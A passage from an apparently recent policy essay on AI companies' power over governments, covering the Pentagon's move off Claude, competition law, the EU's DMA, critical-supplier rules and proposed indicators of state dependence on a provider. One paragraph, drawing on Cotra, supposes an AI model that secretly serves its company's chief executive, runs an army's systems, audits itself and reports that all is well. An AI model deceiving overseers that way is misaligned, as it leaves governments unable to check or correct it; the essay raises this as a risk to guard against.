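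The Pentagon couldn't stop using Claude at once because it needed it for the war against Iran. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) quotes its chief AI officer as saying on March 17 that even starting the change would take more than a month. Such changes are slow, Scientific American explained, because engineers have to remove the model from each system separately, and its replacement needs security approval before it can access classified files. Operators who have learned where one model tends to go wrong also have to learn this again for the next.

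By September 10 about 90% of the work had moved, including everything on Maven. Michael told Vincent that the military's users liked the new ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than either, though he had a strong incentive to say so. The Pentagon stopped using Claude more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

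Its replacement time was therefore a little over seven months. This figure is useful because governments seldom find out how long it takes to replace a provider. A typical agency would probably take longer, because the Pentagon had a huge budget, several competitors eager for the work and a defence secretary who wanted it done quickly.

The courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted lawfully when it used two different laws against Anthropic, which led to two cases. In August a federal judge in San Francisco called one designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two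 votes to one (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider on October 13. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to.

The majority of a federal court in Washington wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to keep it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This resembles Pettit's worry about domination, because an army that can't check or replace its software has good reason to worry about who can change it.

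But the same reasoning applies to the Pentagon. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars and argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic's restriction on surveillance also protected citizens who had no part in the negotiations. Someone who dislikes unchecked power might side with Anthropic or the Pentagon, or prefer that Congress decide what the military may do with AI.

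The state was also divided. In June, the Commerce Department was working out how to restore users' access to Anthropic's models while the Pentagon was still removing them. In September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban despite comments from the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

In February, Anthropic had real power over the Pentagon, which kept using its model in a war after calling the company a threat to national security, but that power was gone by October. The Pentagon had more alternatives to Anthropic than to SpaceX. Still, it replaced Anthropic with other AI companies and never tried to do without them all. If every leading company had insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, force a company to cooperate or build a model itself.

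### Protection from the same company

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that AI could make a single company much harder to replace than any earlier provider. Cotra notes that police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Similarly, if AI can find weaknesses in important software, defenders need AI to find and fix them first. If AI can run subtle frauds at high speed, auditors will need it too, and armies will need it against other armies that use it.

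This isn't dangerous in itself if many companies sell AI of similar quality. Cotra thinks that could change once AI does most of the research that improves AI. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI made research ten times faster, that lead would amount to thirty months of progress at today's pace. The rival might speed up just as much, but if it did so three months later, the gap in ability would still grow. Other companies' AI might then not be good enough to check the leader's. In Cotra's words, we might have to rely "entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude".

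Larkford could in principle hire an outside auditor to check its dispatch provider, but in Cotra's scenario there is no such auditor. A model that secretly served its company's chief executive could run the army's systems, inspect itself and report that all was well. The company could also keep its best model for its own use, and a government might then not know how far behind it was.

Much depends on how fast AI improves once it does the research, as Cotra acknowledges. A rival that could hire the leader's staff or learn from its products might catch up. Governments also have powers that don't depend on having the best AI. They can cut off a data centre's electricity, arrest its owners, or issue an order by letter, as happened in June. But officials have to know what the company has built and act while they still can.

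The first step of Cotra's argument is already partly true. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a preview of Anthropic's most advanced model found critical weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They also point out that most successful break-ins still rely on basic failings, such as missing updates and default passwords. Organisations can fix many of these without buying anything from an AI company.

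### A state that doesn't need its people

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil. Some governments that live on oil money neglect schools and roads because they don't need educated workers or willing taxpayers to stay rich, a problem political scientists call the resource curse. They argue that if AI does most of the work, governments and companies everywhere could have the same incentive to neglect people. A company would have no reason to train young workers, and a government funded by taxes on a few AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy and content.

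This scenario overlaps with gradual disempowerment but focuses on powerful people's incentives. It would also be a break from the past, because a company whose work was done by AI would have no workers to retain. United Fruit built schools and hospitals because its workers kept leaving. Even the East India Company needed Bengal's farmers alive to tax them, though many still died in the famine of 1770.

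Oil doesn't ruin every country that has it. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its people have benefited greatly. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied many countries over more than a century and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic, though other researchers disagree. Retired people also fit the theory poorly. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Drago and Laine could answer that retired people paid taxes for decades and have working children, and that nobody knows how a democracy would treat its people if almost none of them worked.

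The US government doesn't yet depend on AI companies for most of its revenue. In the 2025 fiscal year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of federal revenue. If that share fell to a third and a few AI companies paid most of the rest, officials would have to worry about those companies' financial health, much as Parliament worried about the East India Company's. Citizens could still vote, but a government that raised taxes on the companies or restricted their products would risk its own revenue.

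### Reasons to doubt it

AI companies face much stiffer competition than Safaricom or SpaceX. Cotra herself says that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been within a few months of one another for about two years. The Pentagon's change of supplier is even better evidence, because it involved real work on classified systems. But customers can compare only released models, and competing companies may rely on the same chips and cloud providers.

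Customers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can't take back downloaded copies. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests of one of them, Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In a simulated break-in with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28 or 29. In another test, which involved turning 41 known software weaknesses into working attacks, it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the weaknesses.

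That gap matters a great deal to a government defending its networks against the best models, but probably much less to a city that wants to answer questions about benefits. An open model could give such a city a fallback that Larkford never had, though the city would still need computers and someone who knew how to run the model. Woodward and Rogoyski add that relying on open models carries political risks, since a government may be uneasy about building its defences on a Chinese model.

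The companies are also less financially secure than their size suggests. Some are losing a lot of money, and share prices in the industry have fallen. Woodward and Rogoyski write that most commercial AI laboratories have more debt relative to their income than would be acceptable in most other industries.

A company that is losing money has to please its customers and lenders, which limits what it can demand. It can still do harm, as Parliament found when it had to rescue the East India Company. If an AI company ran benefits systems in a dozen countries and couldn't pay for its computers, those governments might have to pay for them. The company's builders and chip suppliers would lose money too, and would probably lobby for a rescue.

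Voters in some American towns have also pushed back by blocking new data centres. This supports Jedlička's point that people organise against technologies they dislike. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, which are harms people can see. But a town that blocks a data centre can still use AI from one in the next state. The votes may make AI more expensive to build, but they are weak evidence of whether people would give up a service they liked to keep control of it.

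## Why do existing tests miss it?

A government that can't rely on voters to warn it has other tests, but officials designed most of them to catch different problems. Larkford in year six is a good case for trying out these tests, because its provider was still excellent and cheap but the city could no longer leave it.

### A monopoly with a good product

Since the late 1970s, American courts and competition authorities have mostly judged companies by the consumer welfare standard. Under this standard, a company's conduct harms consumers if it raises prices or reduces output, quality or innovation. The standard sets no numerical threshold, but an authority needs evidence that such harm has happened or is likely. Larkford's ambulances were arriving sooner and its taxes had fallen, so an authority would have had no case.

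American law doesn't forbid monopoly itself either. In 1966 the Supreme Court distinguished companies that deliberately acquire or maintain monopoly power from those that grow through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Larkford's provider had a superior product. Its low first bid would have been illegal only if the provider had sold below cost and was likely to recover the loss later. Even the 40% price rise in year ten would probably have been legal, because American law generally lets a company that gained its monopoly lawfully charge what it likes.

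The best-known attack on the standard is *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (Khan, 2017), written by a law student who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two American competition authorities. Khan argued that authorities who look mainly at short-term prices can't see a platform's power growing. Amazon made little profit for years because it priced below cost and expanded into new businesses, and many other companies came to rely on it to reach their customers. In one of Khan's examples, Amazon cut its diaper prices sharply while trying to buy a rival seller, bought it in 2010, and then withdrew some of the discounts. Parents were better off during the price cuts, so a regulator who looked only at prices would have approved. Khan proposed either going back to older competition law, which paid more attention to market structure, or making dominant platforms serve everyone on fair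 terms, as railways have to.

Defenders of the standard reply that it already covers quality and innovation, and that it can count future harm if there is evidence of it. Melamed and Petit (2019), in *The Misguided Assault on the Consumer Welfare Standard in the Age of Platform Markets*, reject both the general criticisms and those specific to platforms. *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform* reviews Khan's examples, including the diapers, and concludes that she hasn't shown Amazon's conduct to be anticompetitive. The defenders have a point about diapers, because parents could still buy them from plenty of other shops. A vaguer standard would also make it easier for officials to punish companies they dislike.

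But in year ten, Larkford's provider demanded both a 40% price rise and an end to an outside audit. The standard covers harms like the price rise, but not the loss of the audit, which changes neither the price nor the speed of an ambulance. The defenders could reasonably say that competition law was never meant to deal with that.

British law is more flexible. The CMA could cap the price of the Airwave radio network without showing that Motorola had broken any law, because in a market investigation it only has to show that some feature of the market harms competition. But if Airwave had still been cheap, the CMA would have had much less reason to investigate.

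### Counting market shares

Authorities usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Hirschman, who studied Nazi Germany's trade with Bulgaria, introduced a version of it in the same 1945 book. The index is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A market with one firm scores 100², or 10,000. In cloud computing, Amazon Web Services (AWS) has about 28% of the world market, Microsoft's Azure 21% and Google 14% (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud Markets*). Squaring these shares gives 784 + 441 + 196 = 1,421. Smaller firms share the remaining 37% and add little.

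American agencies call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. They use the index mainly to review mergers, and Larkford's provider never merged, so they would have had no reason to calculate it.

The index also doesn't measure how hard it is to switch providers. Suppose two countries each have ten firms selling dispatch services, and each firm serves a tenth of the cities. Both markets score 10 × 10², or 1,000, which is well below the threshold. In the first country all the firms use the same record format and a city can change provider in two months, while in the second each firm has its own format and a change takes eighteen months. Treating each city as a separate market doesn't help, because each city uses only one firm, so the score is 10,000 in both countries.

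Akimitsu calculated the index for each layer of the AI supply chain, using figures available in July 2026. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce that score.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
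| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu concludes that regulators and commentators pay most attention to the least concentrated layers. Competition authorities also have little power over the most concentrated ones, which are often in other countries. For example, an American merger review can't create a competitor to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the printing machines.

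These scores are useful for finding places where alternatives are scarce, but much less useful for judging whether a particular customer could leave. The score for AI models comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. Akimitsu cautions that OpenRouter is one platform, not a census. Its customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably less dependent than most on any one company's models. In the month when AI models scored about 1,150, the Pentagon was still months away from finishing its move off Claude.

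A market with a lower score can also give suppliers more immediate power over their customers. A chipmaker that falls out with ASML can keep using the machines it owns for a while, although it will eventually need ASML's parts and engineers. The cloud market scores a seventh as much, but a cloud customer can lose its service the same day.

Akimitsu also shows that the index depends heavily on whether one counts developers or countries. For developers releasing frontier AI models, it was around 490 in 2025 if each is counted separately. If all the developers in a country count as one, it was about 5,500 in the part of 2026 covered, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. A British ministry needs the first number if it is worried about a company's prices, and the second if it is worried about an order from Washington like the one that cut off Fable 5.

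### The gatekeeper rules

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) lets regulators act without first proving harm. Once the European Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for a service, the company has six months to comply with a list of rules, such as letting users move their data. If it doesn't, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

A European Commission staff paper from April 2026 sets out the thresholds. The company must have had annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or have been worth at least €75 billion in the last of those years. In each of the three years, the service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU.

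Larkford's provider would have fallen far short of these thresholds. Even if it served thirty other cities of the same size and every resident used it every month, it would have 9.3 million users and 31 customers. The thresholds suit app stores and marketplaces, where thousands of businesses use one platform to reach millions of people, but a government that depends on a provider counts as one customer at most.

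Officials can override the thresholds in either direction. A company that exceeds them can argue that its service isn't a gateway. By April the Commission had received fifteen such requests, accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated the other five further. It agreed not to designate Gmail or Outlook.com, partly because email runs on open standards. Gmail is close to a case of benign scale, since people can write to its users from any other email service.

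The Commission can also designate a service that falls below the thresholds. On December 8, 2026, it used this power to designate AWS and Azure, the first cloud services to come under the law. The law had not covered them before because most of their customers are organisations, which makes individual users hard to count. Their market scores below 1,800 on the concentration index, but according to Kirkwood, the Commission found that other companies had become strongly dependent on the two services and that technical features made it difficult to switch.

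The Commission was slow to act on Amazon and Microsoft, which by its own account had led the cloud market for nearly two decades. The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) reports that the Commission opened its investigations in November 2025 and told the companies in June 2026 that it expected to designate them. The companies must comply by June 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations*, explains that the rules' duty to make services work with competitors' also doesn't extend to cloud computing, although the Commission is considering whether to change that.

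The DMA barely reaches AI companies so far. It applies only to listed kinds of service, and generative AI isn't one of them (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). "Virtual assistants" are on the list, but by April no company had told the Commission that its assistant met the thresholds. *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* (Crofts, 2026) reported in June that large technology companies were giving the Commission user numbers for their assistants. In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament*, the European Commission (2026) says it will look further at whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, but concludes that the law doesn't need revising.

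In August 2026 the Commission did designate ChatGPT under a different law, the Digital Services Act, as a very large search engine with 159.1 million search users in the EU. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, public health and the variety of news people see, and pay for independent audits. Researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI. The data could help them study how ChatGPT chooses its sources, but it is unlikely to show whether a ministry could manage without OpenAI.

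The DMA lets the Commission designate a company early, and apply only some of the rules to it, if the company doesn't yet have an entrenched position but foreseeably will. This power could work as an early warning, but by April 2026 the Commission had never used it.

### When a supplier fails

Financial supervisors come closest to asking the right question. They worry that many banks might rely on the same technology company and could all stop working if it did.

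In Britain, a 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Officials consider how important the service is, how many financial firms use it and how easily those firms could replace it. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury hadn't designated anyone.

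The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also makes substitutability one of the criteria for naming a supplier critical. Supervisors consider whether real alternatives exist, how much time and money it would take to move data and work to one, and how risky the move would be. In November 2025 they named nineteen critical suppliers, which included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

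Much of the information comes from the financial firms. Each has to keep a register of its technology contracts. For services that support important functions, the firm records whether it could replace the supplier easily, with difficulty or not at all, whether it could bring the work back in-house, and whether it has an exit plan. If Larkford had been a bank, it would have had to record in year six that nobody else could run its dispatch room, however good the service was.

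A firm that has never tried to switch suppliers may report in the registers that switching would be easy, and a switch described as "highly complex" could take six months or three years. The rules also cover only finance, and supervisors mainly use them to prevent breakdowns and cyberattacks, so a supplier that never breaks down but dictates its terms could pass every inspection.

### Whose law applies?

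The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) is a scoring system for public bodies that buy cloud services. According to arc42's *EU CSF*, it covers who controls a service, which countries' laws affect it and which outside suppliers it depends on. The scoring has eight objectives: strategic, legal, data and AI, operational, supply chain, technological, security, and environmental.

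A service receives a level from 0 (no sovereignty) to 4 (full sovereignty). Level 2 stands for control over data and level 3 for technological autonomy, according to the European Commission (2026). The service also receives an overall score based on 48 criteria. The buyer sets the minimum level before choosing a supplier.

This framework would have helped the International Criminal Court see the risk of relying on Microsoft, because it covers the danger that a foreign government will use its own law against a customer. It would have been less helpful in Larkford. Suppose a European city bought its dispatch service from a local company with European owners, staff and data centres. The company could score very well and still be the only one able to send an ambulance. The operational objective partly covers how easily a customer could move its work elsewhere, but a buyer who looked only at the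 total score could miss a poor score on that objective.

### Free elections and safe models

Democracy indices measure something broader. Freedom House, an American organisation, scores countries out of 100 on 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, asks thousands of experts about elections, courts, legislatures, the press and much else. Larkford had free elections and a free press in year ten, so a country of a hundred Larkfords could score close to the maximum.

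Some of the questions come closer to detecting this kind of power. Freedom House asks whether elected officials really determine government policy, and V-Dem has experts judge how much political power comes with wealth. An expert who knew about the audit that Larkford dropped might give the country a lower score. But few experts would hear of it, and a lower score wouldn't identify the provider. V-Dem also asks whether other states control a country's domestic policy. It could easily add a similar question about companies, but experts would struggle to answer it from newspapers.

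AI companies' safety frameworks mostly concern what a model could do if people misused it or lost control of it. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and improving AI itself. Google DeepMind's equivalent added harmful manipulation that September. Neither framework limits how widely institutions can rely on a model, so a model could be safe on all these measures even if half the world's tax offices relied on it.

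The companies do write about power elsewhere. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The constitution lists three considerations for judging legitimacy: whether someone gained the power by a fair process, whether the power is subject to real checks, and whether they are open about it. Building better products is one of its examples of a fair process. Larkford's provider would do well on process but badly on checks once it had talked the council out of an audit. But the constitution guides Claude's behavior and doesn't commit Anthropic to measuring how many governments could replace it.

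### Who would ask for a warning?

Governments could have combined the better parts of these instruments years ago. They haven't, partly because few people have much to gain from it. Users are satisfied, and acting on a warning would mean paying for a fallback they may never need.

Officials save money by relying on the provider long before any danger appears. Suppose a city's provider has a 5% chance each year of starting to abuse its power. A mayor who serves four years has about a 19% chance of seeing that happen (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19). A fallback might be well worth its cost to the city, but about four in five mayors who paid for one would leave office having spent more money and never needed it. An official who signed the contract has a further reason not to investigate it.

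Foreign competition and pressure can also discourage governments from restraining a company. A government with a leading AI company may hesitate to restrain it while foreign competitors are strong, as England and the Dutch Republic did with their trading companies. A government that restrains a foreign company can face retaliation. PYMNTS describes the EU's technology laws as a source of conflict in its trade talks with the United States, which strongly opposes applying them to American companies. Some of the companies have told the Commission that the DMA's thresholds may target firms from particular countries. They have an interest in saying so, but most of the designated gatekeepers are American.

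Some people do want concentrations of power detected. When the Commission consulted the public about AI and the DMA, many respondents asked it to designate the big cloud services, and it later did. Regulators also learn a lot from competitors and business customers, who have a financial reason to complain. But Larkford's two rival vendors had stopped bidding, and its only customer, the city, was pleased.

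### Parts worth reusing

The financial registers are the easiest to copy. A government could require the bodies that run ambulances, benefits and courts to record which suppliers they couldn't replace, as banks already do. It would get better answers if it asked how many months a replacement would take and had somebody check a sample.

It could borrow from the DMA a threshold that officials can correct in both directions. A large provider could escape closer supervision by showing that customers can leave, as Google did with Gmail, and officials could add a small provider that customers can't leave. The DMA also lets officials designate a company before it becomes entrenched. They haven't used this power, but it would have been appropriate for Larkford in its third or fourth year.

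The cloud framework shows that a public buyer can set minimum conditions before it signs. Buyers could set conditions on replacement time in the same way, whoever owns the provider. Once a buyer has signed, Britain's market investigations are a useful model, because they let an authority act without first finding that a company did something wrong.

The concentration index is easy to calculate, and officials can use it to decide which markets to examine first. Akimitsu also labels every figure as a direct measurement, a calculation, an estimate or a stand-in for something else. Officials who measure dependence will have to use many estimates, and similar labels would help a council decide how much to trust each one.

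A government would still have to check what its own staff can do. Banks record whether they could bring a service back in-house, but Larkford could not have learned from any of these instruments how many of its employees could still run a dispatch room or judge whether the provider ran it well.

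## Which indicators could tell harmless size from lost control?

Larkford's council could have counted the city's remaining dispatchers in an afternoon, but it had no reason to think the number mattered. Several researchers have suggested indicators that governments should watch instead of prices and market shares. These suggestions give governments useful questions to ask, but none comes with a tested warning level.

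### What researchers have proposed

Kulveit and colleagues, who developed the thesis of gradual disempowerment, want to track how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and the state. For the economy, they would measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they would measure how much of what people read and watch is still made by humans. For politics, they suggest tracking AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how complicated laws become, because citizens can't easily contest a law they can't understand. They also want early warnings of feedback between these areas, for instance when AI takes part in lobbying.

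The proposed indicators are part of a research agenda, and no data was collected for them. The agenda leaves open where the tipping points are and how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces them. Some of the measures would be hard to interpret. For example, tax codes were unreadable long before chatbots, so unreadable laws are not necessarily a sign of AI's influence. All of the measures also describe a whole society, so a government couldn't use them to decide which provider to examine. If AI wrote 60% of a country's news, the figure would be the same whether one company supplied the AI or fifty did.

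*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations between individual users and Claude, and found a severe risk of disempowerment, for example through reinforcing a user's distorted beliefs, in fewer than one in a thousand. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this risk, which is another reason to distrust satisfaction scores. But a city can be unable to replace its provider even when its residents' own judgment is sound.

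Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, comes closer to what a city would need. He argues that the risk to human rights is greatest when four conditions hold together: people need the service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and people have no effective way to get those decisions reviewed. He doesn't treat size alone as wrong. His review draws on economics, law and labour studies, and each condition is plausible, but he doesn't measure any of them or test whether the four together predict harm. It is also unclear how hard a provider must be to replace before it meets the second condition.

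In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) proposes five conditions for a country to be able to revise a decision about AI after committing to it. Its institutions have to recognise and retain relevant knowledge, share it with one another, protect people who raise serious challenges, give somebody the authority to make corrections, and keep a workable alternative.

Tran illustrates the last two with two imaginary hospitals. One has a committee that can order the hospital to suspend a system, but the hospital cannot work safely without it. The other could easily move to a new system, but nobody there has to consider complaints about the current one. An inspector who checked for only one of these safeguards would pass a hospital that lacks the other.

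Tran drew the five conditions from 72 sources chosen for their relevance but didn't keep a record of the search, so nobody can check what it left out. For the United States, China and France, Tran found national statistics on research spending, skills and broadband, but little on correction or exit. The International Monetary Fund's AI preparedness index, for example, gave the United States 0.77, France 0.70 and China 0.64 for 2023. It measures readiness to adopt AI, so a country could raise its score while becoming more dependent on its suppliers.

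*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes five signs that institutions are losing the capacity to make their own decisions:

- AI systems make recommendations ever faster than people can decide on them.
- Experts who work on preventing problems leave their jobs sooner.
- Institutions can no longer coordinate without AI.
- People challenge AI recommendations less often.
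- Policy drifts towards goals that no group of citizens has endorsed.

The paper measures none of these five indicators. Some are also ambiguous. For example, people might challenge recommendations less often because the recommendations have improved. How long experts stay is the most practical indicator, since personnel departments already record it.

The same paper includes a simulation in which institutions reach a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or anywhere from 8 to 50 years under other assumptions. Each year, the model multiplies an institution's capacity by

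1 − δD − α

where D is the share of decisions it delegates to AI, δ is the yearly loss from delegating (8%), and α is the yearly loss from disuse (9%), which applies only when the institution doesn't use its capacity. This number can never exceed 1, so capacity can fall or stay level but never recover. The paper treats it as a robust finding that the decline becomes irreversible, but the equation assumes as much.

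Its evidence for the percentages is also weak. It relies partly on a 1989 book that it describes as tracking the privatisation of British prisons, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992. It cites a paper called "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory" as evidence that skills are lost through disuse. It also says the United States spent $150 billion on prevention in 2007, or 86% of federal spending. That would put total federal spending at about $175 billion, but it was around $2.7 trillion. The proposed signs may still be worth measuring, but the estimate of 15 to 20 years is too poorly supported to plan around.

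### Nine things to measure

The table turns the better parts of these proposals into measures that a government could apply to one provider at a time. Indicators marked "new" don't come from any of the papers above. The warning levels are all new and untested, so they are only starting points.

| Indicator | Measure | Data source | Illustrative warning level | Likeliest false alarm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
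| Replacement time | Time to restore the service without the provider, divided by the longest outage people could tolerate | Timed drills and trial migrations | Above 1 | A water network that nobody could rebuild quickly but that the state could lawfully take over | Tran and Marciniak; the ratio is new |
| Public expertise | Public employees who can specify, audit or price the service, counting only the scarcest skill | Staff records and a yearly practical test | Fewer than three people | A small town that shares experts with its neighbours | Tran; the three skills are new |
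| Refusals that held | Serious disputes in the past five years in which the state got its way for at least a year | Contract files and rulings by courts and regulators | Three or more disputes and no win | A state that made unreasonable demands and rightly backed down | New |
| Operating data | Whether another organisation could run the service from the state's own copy of the records | A yearly restoration test | The test fails, or the copy is over a week old | Records the state shouldn't hold, such as private messages | Marciniak and Tran; the test is new |
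| Cost of leaving | Money and working time that a typical user and a poor user would lose by switching | Testers who try to leave | More than a week's income for either | A remote village where any second provider would be expensive | Marciniak; the measure is new |
| Appeal and organising | Share of complaints that somebody independent of the provider could decide, and any reprisals against organisers | A sample of complaints, and interviews with the people who made them | Below 90%, or one confirmed reprisal | A tribunal that could decide every complaint but hasn't published its powers | Marciniak and Tran; the measure is new |
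| Independent critics | Share of likely critics who get over a tenth of their income from the provider or reach over half their audience through it | Published accounts and audience surveys | More than half | Critics who take the money and still criticise | New |
| Public functions | How many of these the provider performs: establishing identity, settling disputes, policing, and levying charges people can't avoid | Contracts and terms of service | Two, or one without outside appeal | A passport printer that only carries out officials' decisions | New |
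| Direction of public capability | Change in public expertise and replacement time as the provider grows | The first two indicators, repeated every year | Three years of decline | Budget cuts that have nothing to do with the provider | Tran and *Policy myopia*; the comparison is new |

### What the state can still do

Replacement time is useful mainly when officials divide it by how long people could manage without the service. If a town would need a year to replace the company that runs its library but could wait two years without serious harm, the ratio is 0.5. Larkford needed eighteen months, or about 550 days, and couldn't go even one day without ambulance dispatch, so its ratio was above 500. In the better-run version of the city, if the twelve dispatchers could run the room by hand for ninety days and the second firm could take over all the calls within sixty, the ratio would be about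 0.67, even though the provider would be just as large.

Tran considers a tested migration stronger evidence of how quickly a provider could be replaced than a list of other vendors or a contractual right to terminate. The alternatives also have to be separate from the provider. Marciniak points out that several AI models may all depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier, so a city could sign up with three AI companies and lose all three in a single outage.

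Changing who owns a service can be faster than building a new one. A city would need decades to lay a second set of water pipes, but it could change the owner in weeks if the law let it take over the company's pipes and keep its engineers. Officials should therefore estimate how long the fastest lawful replacement would take. They should also check that the engineers would stay, because forcing people to explain how the valves work is harder for a state than seizing the pipes.

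The total number of technical staff can be a misleading measure of public expertise. A department might have forty software engineers and six auditors but nobody who can tell whether a 40% price rise reflects higher costs. It would score zero for expertise because it couldn't negotiate the next contract on its own. A good test would be to ask staff to estimate last year's bill from the amount of work done, before they see the invoice. Officials could also track how long the experts have been in their jobs, since experienced people may leave well before staff numbers fall.

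The most direct evidence that a state can overrule a provider is a history of successful refusals. Britain's price cap on the Airwave radio network would count. If there have been no disputes, officials should record the result as unknown, because the provider may have been reasonable or officials may have stopped asking for anything it would refuse. Tran similarly notes that an institution can keep a working way to correct mistakes even when it has had no need to use it. Officials should also ignore trivial wins, because a provider that wants to avoid an audit might willingly give way on a minor matter such as the colour of its ambulances.

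A contract can easily promise access to the operating data, but that access is hard to use. Marciniak calls data portability "largely formal" if the formats aren't compatible or the transfer costs too much. Larkford might have had the right to download every emergency call since the first year, but a new dispatcher would also need to know which roads flood and which addresses the software gets wrong. A restoration test would reveal such gaps by having an outside team use the city's latest copy of the data to handle a day of simulated calls.

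### What citizens can still do

Users may stay with a provider because they are satisfied or because leaving is too hard, so a low switching rate is compatible with both harmless size and complete dependence. Measuring how hard it is to leave would be more informative, but also more difficult. Paid testers could try to move their records, contacts and payments to another service and record how long it takes.

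The testers should include people with little money or confidence, because an average switching time would hide the difference between a lawyer who can switch in an hour and a pensioner who needs a week. With a gap like that, the most demanding customers may leave first, as they did on Nigeria's railway.

Complaint channels can also mislead. *Policy myopia* warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution sets up formal ways to object, almost never grants an objection, and looks more accountable as a result. A low success rate doesn't prove this, because most complaints may be mistaken. Inspectors could test the channel by submitting complaints they know to be justified. If they report 100 wrongly calculated benefits and the provider corrects 95, the channel works, even if few ordinary complaints succeed. If the provider corrects only 20, the channel is failing, even if residents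 seem content.

Inspectors should check separately whether users are free to organise. In company towns, a miner could complain about his roof and get it mended, but lose his house for joining a strike. Inspectors should interview the first people who tried to organise other users, and find out whether those organisers still have their jobs, accounts and contracts.

Criticism also depends on people who can speak without risking their funding or audience. Marciniak notes that free cloud computing gives universities tools they couldn't otherwise afford, but may steer their research towards topics that suit the provider's platform. Officials could start by listing the organisations likely to notice a problem, such as local newspapers, the university, professional associations and patients' groups. They should make the list before looking at anyone's funding, to avoid choosing critics who give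 the answer they want. If five out of eight depend on the provider for money or their audience, the share is 63%, which is above the warning level.

It would be useful to know how many of its critics a provider could hurt, even if it has never punished anyone, since it may not have needed to. But this count would not show whether those critics have kept quiet. A newspaper may reach most of its readers through a search engine and still attack the search engine's owner every week.

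### Which way things are moving

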